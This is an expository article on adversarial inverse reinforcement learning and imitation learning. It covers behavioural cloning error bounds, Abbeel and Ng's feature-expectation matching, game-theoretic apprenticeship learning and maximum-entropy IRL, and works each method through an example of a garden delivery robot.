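# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and the limits that matching an expert's features places on behaviour

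## Learning from demonstrations: rewards, policies and expected features

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is a form of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a machine to act from recorded behaviour (the demonstrations) of a person or program that already acts well (the expert). It trains two models together. The first is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The second is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert and not from the policy. Training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's, and pushes the discriminator towards fewer mistakes. An engineer can then extract a reward function from the trained discriminator. The reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each pair of situation and action.

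If training converges, so that neither model can improve against the other, the policy matches the expert on everything the discriminator can measure. The method matters for safety because such a policy, the argument goes, will not do what the expert would not do. How far that argument holds depends on the exact meanings of "match" and "measure", which come from older work on rewards and imitation.

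### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its usual setting is the Markov decision process, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) define in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The process has a set of states and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a starting distribution gives the chance of beginning in each state. A horizon, which may be infinite, fixes the number of steps. The process also has a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

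A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. The value of a policy is the discounted total of reward that it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

Most of what follows uses the example of a delivery robot that carries parcels across a garden by one of three routes. A feature is any measurable quantity of a state or action. Each trip gets a score on three features: whether the parcel arrived, how long the trip took as a fraction of an hour, and whether the robot entered the flower bed.

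| Route | Delivered | Time | Entered the flower bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the bed | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Paved and direct | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Paved, with a long wait | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The expert, say a gardener with a remote control, always takes the direct paved route. Trips are short and finite, so the example ignores discounting (γ = 1).

Writing down the reward is easy for three routes and three features, but harder for highway driving, an example given by Abbeel and Ng (2004) in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could state those weights with confidence. They report that in practice engineers adjust the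 reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, which is much harder than demonstrating the task.

### Behavioural cloning and its compounding errors

In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) divide imitation learning into methods that replicate the expert's behaviour directly and methods that infer the objective behind it. Direct replication, called behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning, with the recorded state as the input and the expert's action as the target, to fit a policy that gives the recorded actions high probability. An early success was ALVINN, a 1988 driving system from Carnegie Mellon University. Its neural network had a single hidden layer of five units and mapped camera images to driving actions. According to Osa and colleagues, it drove across North America.

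Cloning remains a standard tool in robotics. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, credits offline human demonstrations with solving tasks on which the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison failed. The survey also describes a limitation common to all versions of cloning: the policy is trained only on the states in the demonstrations, not on the unfamiliar states that its own errors lead to. The gardener never left the paving, so the recordings don't show how to get back onto it. A cloned policy that drifts a wheel's width onto the soil has no demonstration to follow, and its next action may well take it further in.

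*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the expected number of mistakes a policy makes when one error can lead to others. Suppose the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. If errors did not affect later states, one would expect about Tε mistakes. But a first error can come at any of the T steps, and the policy may then go wrong at every remaining step, so the worst case is of the order of T²ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of a hundred steps, the bound rises from 0.1 expected mistakes to 10. The bound is tight, in that the loss on some problems does grow with the square of T.

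One remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner runs its current policy, the expert labels the states it reached with the action they would have taken there, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Mistakes then grow in proportion to the task length T, provided that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. This method requires the expert to be available throughout training.

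Later work has shown that the quadratic growth is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gives to the expert's action. They proved that long tasks need no more demonstrations than short ones if the total reward stays within a fixed range and the learner chooses from a class of policies that is not too complex and contains the expert's own. Their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game fit the theory. The result probably depends heavily on the class containing the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found in its experiments that cloning errors depended strongly on the horizon, and suggests that misspecification (no policy in the learner's class equals the expert's) explains this more than a shortage of data does.

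Robots pose a further difficulty because their actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the system damps out disturbances by itself and the expert is smooth and predictable. The result holds for smooth, deterministic imitators. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time, can avoid this growth, and so can simple ones if the demonstrations are varied enough. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) similarly finds a worst-case error that doubles with each added step, and proves that committing to several actions at once reduces it.

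Inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to avoid the problem. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) gives the usual reason: the learned reward ranks whole trajectories instead of fitting one decision at a time, so a policy that has drifted off course can still gain reward by returning. This is right, but the policy has to practise in the environment to benefit. The lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues covers every algorithm that learns from the recordings alone, including inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that can drive around the garden during training will reach the soil, collect less reward there and learn to leave. A robot that has only the recordings and a reward inferred from them is not obviously better off than a clone.

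### Inferring a reward, and why the demonstrations do not settle it

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) states the problem as extracting the reward function that observed behaviour optimises in a Markov decision process. Learning a reward is appealing partly because it should transfer better than a policy. Abbeel and Ng attribute to reinforcement learning as a whole the view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

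The problem as stated has too many solutions. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has value zero, so all policies are optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward is therefore consistent with any demonstrations, but it is useless because a robot that maximises it may do anything. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy, and they proposed heuristics that choose, from all the rewards under which the expert is optimal, one that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. These heuristics rule out the zero reward, but they only provide a way to choose a reward, without evidence that it is what the expert wanted.

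Many rewards fit the demonstrations even after the zero reward is excluded. Suppose that the gardener's reward is a weighted sum of the three features, with a penalty of 1 for each hour and a penalty of b for entering the bed. The direct route scores higher than the long wait for any b. It scores higher than the route through the flower bed whenever b is more than 0.3, since that short cut saves 0.3 of an hour. Penalties of 0.31 and 31 therefore both fit the demonstrations. The weight on delivery doesn't affect the comparison, because all three routes deliver, so a reward that penalised the robot for every parcel it handed over would fit just as well.

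Some of this freedom is harmless. Gleave and Toyer point out that doubling a reward, or reshaping it in certain ways, never changes which policy is best. Other differences change the best policy, perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reached. For example, a flower-bed penalty of 0.31 and one of 31 both explain the gardener's demonstrations perfectly, but they lead to different behaviour if someone closes the direct path and the robot has to choose between the bed and the long wait. With a penalty of 0.31, the robot loses 0.51 in total by crossing the bed and 1 by waiting, so it drives over the flowers, whereas with a penalty of 31 it waits.

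### Feature expectations and the occupancy measure

Abbeel and Ng found a way to make use of demonstrations without settling which reward is the right one. They assume that the reward is linear in known features, r(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is a list of unknown weights. They then define the feature expectations of a policy, the discounted total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

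μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

The value of the policy follows in a few steps. Substitute the linear reward into the definition of value, and then move w outside the expectation, which is allowed because the weights are constants:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ] = w·E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

A policy's value now depends on the policy only through μ(π), a list with one number per feature. Two policies with the same list earn the same reward under every w, including the expert's unknown w. One can estimate the expert's list without knowing w by adding up the features along each demonstration and averaging the totals.

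In the garden, the gardener's feature expectations are the row for the direct route, (1, 0.5, 0). With weights of 1 for delivery, −1 for time and −2 for the flower bed, that route is worth 0.5, the long wait 0 and the trip through the bed −1.2. A policy may also mix routes. Suppose a robot tosses a coin before each trip, going through the bed on heads and taking the long wait on tails. Its feature expectations are (1, 0.6, 0.5) and its value is −0.6, halfway between the values of the two routes. No single trip has these features, because each trip either enters the flower bed or does not. Feature expectations are averages over trips, so they do not determine how the features are distributed across trips.

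A finer description keeps track of every state and action separately. Ho and Ermon use the occupancy measure, which counts how often, with discounting, a policy visits each pair of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, but the algebra is the same. The value of a policy is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, even if the reward is not linear in the features. Replacing the reward with the features in that sum gives the feature expectations μ(π), so the occupancy measure ρ determines them. The feature expectations don't determine the occupancy measure if the features omit some difference between two policies.

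The occupancy measure also determines the policy in every state the policy reaches. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a in that state, and on this basis Ho and Ermon treat policies and occupancy measures as interchangeable. In a state the policy never reaches, both numbers are zero and the ratio is undefined. Two policies can therefore share an occupancy measure but act differently in states that neither reaches, which matters only if something puts the agent in one of those states.

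### Generative adversarial networks

The adversarial part comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two neural networks against each other, which they compare to counterfeiters and police. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of digits, and a discriminator D outputs the probability that a sample came from the real data and not from the generator. If a sample x has probability p(x) under the real data and q(x) under the generator, and the discriminator sees equal numbers of each, training sets D(x) to maximise p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)). The maximum is at D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so a sample that is four times as likely to come from the data as from the generator gets 0.8. When the generator reproduces the data exactly, p equals q and the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything.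 For imitation, a policy replaces the generator and the expert's behaviour replaces the data. If the expert always takes the direct route, but the robot takes it on three trips out of four and cuts through the flower bed on the fourth, the optimal discriminator assigns 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 0.57, to a direct trip and 0 to a trip through the bed.

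## The view that matching expected features is enough

An engineer who wants a robot to perform as well as the gardener may not need to know the gardener's reward. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning method builds on this idea by searching for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. The search produces a series of rewards, but it uses each one only to find the next policy to try, and none has to be the expert's own. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) still presents feature matching as a way around the ambiguity of rewards, since a policy that matches the expert's features performs comparably even if the recovered reward is wrong.

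### From close features to close values

Besides the linear reward, Abbeel and Ng assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The expert may be trying to maximise this reward without fully succeeding. Suppose the search has found a policy π with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε, where μ_E is the expert's list of feature expectations and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of squares). Then for any weights w of length at most 1:

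|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E|

= |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

≤ 1 · ε = ε

The first two lines follow from V(π) = w·μ(π). The third uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The last line applies the two assumptions. Weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 also have length at most 1, so the expert's weights meet the length condition. The argument uses no other property of the weights, so the bound holds for every reward whose weights meet that condition.

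Suppose the robot takes the direct route on 99 trips out of 100 and drives through the flower bed on the other. Its feature expectations are (1, 0.497, 0.01), which are about 0.0104 away from the gardener's (1, 0.5, 0). Under any reward with a weight vector of length at most 1, the robot's average reward per trip is at most about 0.0104 below the gardener's.

The limit on the length of w fixes the units in which ε counts as small, even though halving a reward never changes which policy is best. If the gardener's penalties are 1 for each hour and 31 for entering the bed, the weights have a length of about 31 and the bound rises to 0.32. That is only slightly above the robot's actual loss here, which is 0.307.

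Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, make a similar objection about the scale of the features. If an engineer records time in days instead of hours, a mismatch of 0.01 means about a quarter of an hour rather than 36 seconds. They show with a two-feature example that a policy can stay within ε of the expert on the engineer's scale and still perform arbitrarily worse than the expert on the true scale. They tested this on a 10 by 10 grid with five random features. Replacing the features with random linear combinations of themselves raised the mean error of one of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms from 0.047 to 0.070, and adding noise to the features raised it to 0.247. The error of Neu and Szepesvári's best method stayed below 0.02. However, the first rise is small compared with the spread between runs, and the error measured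 departures from the expert's actions, which Abbeel and Ng did not set out to minimise. The theoretical objection doesn't depend on the experiment. Someone has to choose the scale of the features, and a poor choice makes the guarantee weak.

### The projection algorithm in the garden

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for finding a matching policy. The simpler one, the projection algorithm, requires the expert's feature expectations and a reinforcement learning program that can find the best policy for any given reward. The algorithm repeatedly updates a point μ̄, the feature expectations of the best combination of policies so far.

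1. Start with any policy, and set μ̄ to its feature expectations.
2. Set the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄. If their length is at most ε, stop.
3. Find the policy that is best under the reward w·φ, and compute its feature expectations μ_new.
4. Draw a straight line from μ̄ to μ_new, move μ̄ to the point on it nearest to μ_E, and go back to step 2.

In step 4, μ̄ moves a fraction α of the way, where α = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖².

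Every route in the garden delivers the parcel, so the weight on delivery stays at zero and only time and the flower bed matter. The algorithm starts with the route through the bed, whose features for time and the flower bed are (0.2, 1). Subtracting these from the gardener's features, (0.5, 0), gives the first weights, (0.3, −1). These weights penalise the flower bed, but they also reward the robot for taking longer, because the gardener's trips take longer than the starting route. The best route under this reward is the long wait, with features (1, 0).

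The closest point to the gardener on the line from (0.2, 1) to (1, 0) is about (0.80, 0.24), 76% of the way along. The second weights are therefore about (−0.30, −0.24), which penalise both time and the flower bed. The direct route is now best, and the match is exact after two iterations.

| Route | Score under (0.3, −1) | Score under (−0.30, −0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Through the bed | −0.94 | −0.30 |
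| Paved and direct | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Paved, with a long wait | 0.30 | −0.30 |

Neither reward is the gardener's. The first rewards the robot for dawdling. The second makes the direct route best but scores the other two routes equally, because its weights are at right angles to the line joining them in feature space. If someone closed the direct path, a robot with this reward would have no reason to prefer the long wait to the flowers. Neither reward gives any credit for delivering the parcel. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns the policy.

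The other algorithm, the max-margin version, changes step 2. It looks for weights of length at most 1 that maximize the margin by which the expert beats every policy found so far, and stops when that margin is no more than ε. The calculation is the same as for a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Gammelli and colleagues criticize the method because an imperfect expert can bring the margin to zero with all weights zero, which gives a useless reward. This is a problem for recovering the reward but not for finding a matching policy, because a margin of zero means that some combination of the policies already found has exactly the expert's feature expectations.

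### How many iterations and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng show that μ̄ gets closer to μ_E at every iteration. While the distance is above ε, each iteration multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²), where k is the number of features, and it begins at √k/(1 − γ) or less. Their Theorem 1 follows: both algorithms stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations, where O hides a constant factor. For three features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each iteration might shrink the distance by less than two parts in 100,000, and the proof allows for about 309,000 iterations. The garden needed two.

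Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) found in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* that the projection algorithm is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimising a function over a convex set. Here the set contains all feature expectations that policies can reach. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in the same state. There are too many corners to list, but the algorithm needs only one new corner at a time, which reinforcement learning can find. Known results for Frank–Wolfe remove the logarithm from Theorem 1. Zahavy and colleagues also added steps that take weight away from unhelpful policies chosen earlier, and proved that the number of iterations then grows only with log(1/ε). The constant multiplying log(1/ε) depends on the shape of the set, so the number of iterations may still be large. In their tests on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving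 simulator, the modified version converged faster.

Theorem 1 takes μ_E as known. In practice an engineer estimates it by averaging m demonstrations, and Theorem 2 states how many are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm stops within the number of iterations in Theorem 1 and returns a policy at most ε worse than the expert, provided that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

For k = 3, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 6/0.0001 = 60,000 and the logarithm of 120 is about 4.79, so the theorem requires about 287,000 demonstrations.

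The required number of demonstrations is so large because the proof covers the worst case. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total of a feature can be anywhere from 0 to 10. The proof reserves half of ε for sampling error and divides that half among three features, so each average has to be correct to within 0.029. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expectation. The inequality uses only the range of the samples, so the result is the same even if the expert does much the same thing every time. The gardener always takes the same route, so a single demonstration gives μ_E exactly. The required number also falls quickly as the tolerance widens. At ε = 1, a tenth of the highest possible total, about 2,900 demonstrations are enough. Neither theorem includes the number of states, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

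Both theorems assume that the features capture the reward exactly, but Abbeel and Ng add that performance degrades gradually if they don't. Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) + e(s), where |e(s)| is at most η. Over a whole run, the e(s) term changes any policy's value by at most η/(1 − γ), so the gap between learner and expert is at most ε + 2η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an η of 0.01 can widen the gap by up to 0.2, twice the ε in the example above. If a missing feature strongly affects the reward, η is large and the bound is too loose to be of much use.

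### The gridworld and the highway

Abbeel and Ng ran their first experiments on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 squares, used one feature per block, and gave each block a one in ten chance of a positive reward. The expert followed the best policy for these rewards, which the learner never saw. With μ_E known exactly, the two algorithms converged at similar rates over 30 iterations, though the projection version was slightly faster.

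Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of demonstrations and compared their method, apprenticeship learning, with three simpler imitators. The first repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert act, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each block. One took each action as often as the expert did there, and the other always took the expert's most common action. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the others needed, and it needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which blocks carried any reward. The imitators with one rule per block never reached the expert's level, because such rules are too simple to express the expert's policy.

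For this grid (k = 64, γ = 0.99), Theorem 2 requires about ten million demonstrations to come within 1% of the highest possible total. The comparison makes the theorem look slightly worse than it is, because the theorem covers every linear reward and any expert, while the experiment scored the learner on one reward with few non-zero weights. The experiment also counted the best policy in the set that the algorithm returned, and picking out that policy requires knowing the true reward. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the theorem is a poor guide to how much data a real task needs.

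The second experiment had no true reward. Abbeel and Ng built a highway simulator in which the car travels at 56 mph, faster than the traffic, and can steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations per style, and the researchers chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. For each style, the table gives the share of time spent in collision, the share spent in the right lane, and the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

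| Style | Collisions, driver | Collisions, learned | Right lane, driver | Right lane, learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.470 | 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Off the road, return to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.291 | 0.267 | 0.108 |
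| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.009 |

The learned policies resemble the demonstrations in every case, though the second spends ten percentage points too much time in the right lane. The weights also make sense, since they are negative for the drivers who avoided collisions, positive for those who sought them, and close to zero for the one who ignored other cars. Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. Because they chose the policies by eye, the experiment is better evidence that two minutes of driving can convey a style than that the algorithm reliably finds that style without human help.

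### Mixtures of policies

Both algorithms may return a combination of policies. If the garden run had stopped after one iteration, its running point of (0.80, 0.24) would have matched none of the three routes. The robot would get those feature expectations by choosing a route at random, as with the earlier coin toss, but with probability 0.76 for the long wait and 0.24 for the bed route. It has to keep to its choice until the trip ends. If it chose again at every step, it could switch plans halfway and end up in places that neither policy visits, and its feature expectations would generally not equal the weighted average of the two routes.

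Abbeel and Ng note that a mixture never needs more than k + 1 policies for k features, so four are enough for three features. Someone who doesn't want a mixture can examine its policies one at a time and pick an acceptable one. For any given reward, at least one of them falls short of the expert by no more than ε, because the best policy in a mixture does at least as well as the mixture's average. Which policy that is depends on the reward, so a person has to judge.

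Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to turn any mixture into a single policy with the same value. If the mixture uses policy j with probability λⱼ, and ρⱼ is that policy's occupancy measure, the single policy is

π(a | s) = Σⱼ λⱼ ρⱼ(s, a) / Σ_b Σⱼ λⱼ ρⱼ(s, b)

where b runs over all the actions. In each state this averages the policies' actions, but it gives more weight to the policies that visit the state often. Averaging the action probabilities without that correction would give the wrong totals. The conversion makes the policy easier to describe, but a robot that crosses the flower bed on 24% of its trips still does so afterwards.

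Both versions match only averages over many runs. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) keeps the linear reward with unknown weights but requires the policy's total reward to have nearly the same distribution as the expert's, whatever the weights are. Because the features can be anything, the set of policies its method searches may be very large.

### A game against the worst possible reward

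Abbeel and Ng's bound keeps a policy's performance within ε of the expert's, so the policy can't be much worse than the expert or much better. The car that learned from a driver who aimed at other cars also hit them. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, tried to keep the lower limit and remove the upper one by using the sign of each feature, that is, whether it is good or bad. An engineer may not know how much a collision matters compared with speed, but surely knows that collisions are bad.

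They describe the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ. An opponent, who stands for everything the learner doesn't know about the reward, then chooses the weights that make the learner look worst in comparison with the expert. The engineer writes each feature so that more of it is better, and the opponent's weights have to be non-negative and add up to 1. The value of the game is

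v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest. The learner therefore tries to maximize its smallest lead. It can always get a lead of zero by copying the expert, so v* is never negative. When v* is positive, the learner beats the expert by at least that much under every reward the opponent could have chosen.

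In the garden example, delivery can be left out because every route achieves it, and time and entering the flower bed count as negatives. The gardener always takes the direct route, so the learner can gain time only by crossing the flowers. Its smallest lead across the two features is therefore zero at best, and only the direct route achieves that, so it copies the gardener. A careless expert might instead toss a coin between the bed route and the long wait, averaging 0.6 of an hour and entering the bed on half the trips. The direct route beats this expert by 0.1 on time and 0.5 on flowers, but the learner can increase its smaller lead by giving up some of its lead on flowers to save time. The solution of the game is to take the direct route on 69% of trips and the bed route on 31%, which gives a lead of 0.19 on both features. The robot then does better than the expert whatever the weights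 are, but it still drives over the flowers on almost a third of its trips, even though a paved route is available.

Syed and Schapire solve the game with a multiplicative weights algorithm. It starts with equal weights on all features and finds the best policy for those weights. It then raises the weight of each feature on which that policy did badly compared with the expert, lowers the other weights, and repeats. The output is an equal mixture of the policies found. With enough iterations and demonstrations, its value is at least V(π_E) + v* − ε. The number of iterations needed grows with log k, compared with k log k for the projection algorithm, so the algorithm needs far fewer iterations when there are many features.

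Matching is a special case of this game. If the engineer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Exceeding the expert on one then means falling short on the other, so the learner can do no better than match the expert exactly. If there is no expert, setting μ_E to zero gives the policy that does best under the worst possible weights.

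The experiments used a small driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and ignored other cars. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
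| Game, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm copied both experts faithfully. The learner that played the game had half as many collisions as the fast expert when it learned from that expert, and none when it learned from the bad one. It drove more dangerously after watching the fast expert than it did with no expert to learn from. This is because, in the worst case, the opponent in the game may put all the weight on speed, and then only a driver at top speed does as well as the fast expert. An expert who is excellent in one respect can therefore hold the learner to that standard even if the learner does worse in every other respect.

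Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, apply a close relative of this method to language models. A mathematics question may have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording or punctuation, and a user needs only one. They assume that the rule for what makes an answer correct belongs to a limited class, but nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. They prove that maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a language model on examples, can then fail. Their own learner scores nearly as well as the demonstrator without having to reproduce the demonstrator's distribution of answers. It may therefore give answers that the demonstrator would never have given, as long as they score as well under the unknown reward.

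## Matching all of the expert's behaviour with a discriminator

In feature matching, a person chooses the features, and the guarantee covers only those features. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) replaces them with a classifier trained on whole states and actions. It builds on earlier work that addressed a different weakness of feature matching, namely that many policies may have the same feature expectations as the expert. Abbeel and Ng's algorithms return whichever of these policies the search reaches.

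### Breaking the tie with maximum entropy

Suppose the engineer in the garden records delivery and time but forgets the flower bed. The gardener's trips take 0.5 hours. A robot that always takes the direct route matches this. So does a robot that drives through the bed on 62.5% of trips, taking 0.2 hours each, and takes the long wait on the rest, taking 1 hour each, since 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5. Any blend of these two robots also matches.

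Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among the matches with the principle of maximum entropy: of all the distributions that fit the known facts, take the most random one, because any other choice adds a preference that the facts don't support. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p log p, which is zero if the robot always makes the same trip and highest if every trip is equally likely. When actions have predictable outcomes, the most random distribution over trips that matches the expert's features has the form

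P(trip) = exp(w·f) / Z(w)

Here f is the list of feature totals for the trip, w is a list of reward weights, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible trips, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trips with equal rewards are equally likely, and a trip with a reward 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. This gives a single random policy, so there is no collection of policies to mix or inspect.

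It remains to find the weights. Ziebart and colleagues choose the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log probability of the demonstrations is

L(w) = w·μ_E − log Z(w)

The slope of the second term is the learner's own feature expectations:

∇ log Z(w) = Σ f exp(w·f) / Z(w) = Σ P(trip) f = μ(π_w)

The slope of L is therefore

∇L(w) = μ_E − μ(π_w)

Each training step raises the weight of any feature the expert collects more of than the learner does, and lowers the weight of any feature the expert collects less of. The weights stop changing exactly when the features match.

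With a weight of zero on time, the robot takes the three routes equally often and averages 0.567 of an hour. The gardener averages 0.5, so the slope is −0.067 and the weight falls. It settles at about −0.64, where the robot takes the bed route on 41% of trips, the direct route on 34% and the long wait on 25%. If the engineer puts the flower bed back on the list, only the direct route matches. The formula gives every trip a nonzero probability, so the robot can't match the gardener exactly, and the weights grow without limit as its behaviour approaches the gardener's.

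Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to predict taxi drivers' routes. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments, and used 22 features such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403, giving it each trip's start and destination. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picked the fastest route and 75.3% for a maximum-margin method.

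Those gains are modest, but researchers have since applied the approach on a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps route model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

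### Randomness in choices and randomness in outcomes

The formula for P(trip) causes problems when actions have uncertain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer give an example in which a long path always reaches the goal, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state with a reward of −100. Simply multiplying the formula by the transition probabilities treats the lucky and unlucky shortcuts as separate trips. The lucky one can then have a high probability because its reward is high, with a penalty of only log 2 for the coin toss. But no policy can take the lucky shortcut without also risking the unlucky one.

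Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved this by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes them. With discounting, the causal entropy of a policy is

H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The policy with the highest causal entropy that matches the expert's features follows from three equations, which a program can solve backwards from the last step:

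Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the same policy, including a bonus for randomness in later actions. V(s) is a softened maximum of these values over the actions. The equations match those of ordinary planning, except that ordinary planning always takes the best action. The expectation in the first equation averages over the possible next states, so the good outcome of a risky shortcut is weighted by its probability. The gradient with respect to the weights is still the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's.

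A formal argument also supports choosing the most random match. Suppose someone has to predict the expert's actions knowing only the feature expectations and how the environment responds, and an opponent may choose any expert consistent with those facts. Ziebart and colleagues proved that the policy with maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case loss, where the loss is the negative log probability given to the expert's actions. This makes it a cautious prediction but not necessarily a cautious way to behave, as illustrated by the robot that crosses the flower bed on 41% of its trips.

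The method also works with imperfect experts. Ziebart and colleagues generated five noisy demonstrations of hovering a simulated helicopter. A maximum-margin method did badly because no reward it could learn has an optimal policy that matches the features of the noisy flights. The maximum causal entropy model treats the noise as randomness in the expert's behaviour. In this setting, the optimal controller for the learned reward always does at least as well as the demonstrations under the true reward.

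### Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

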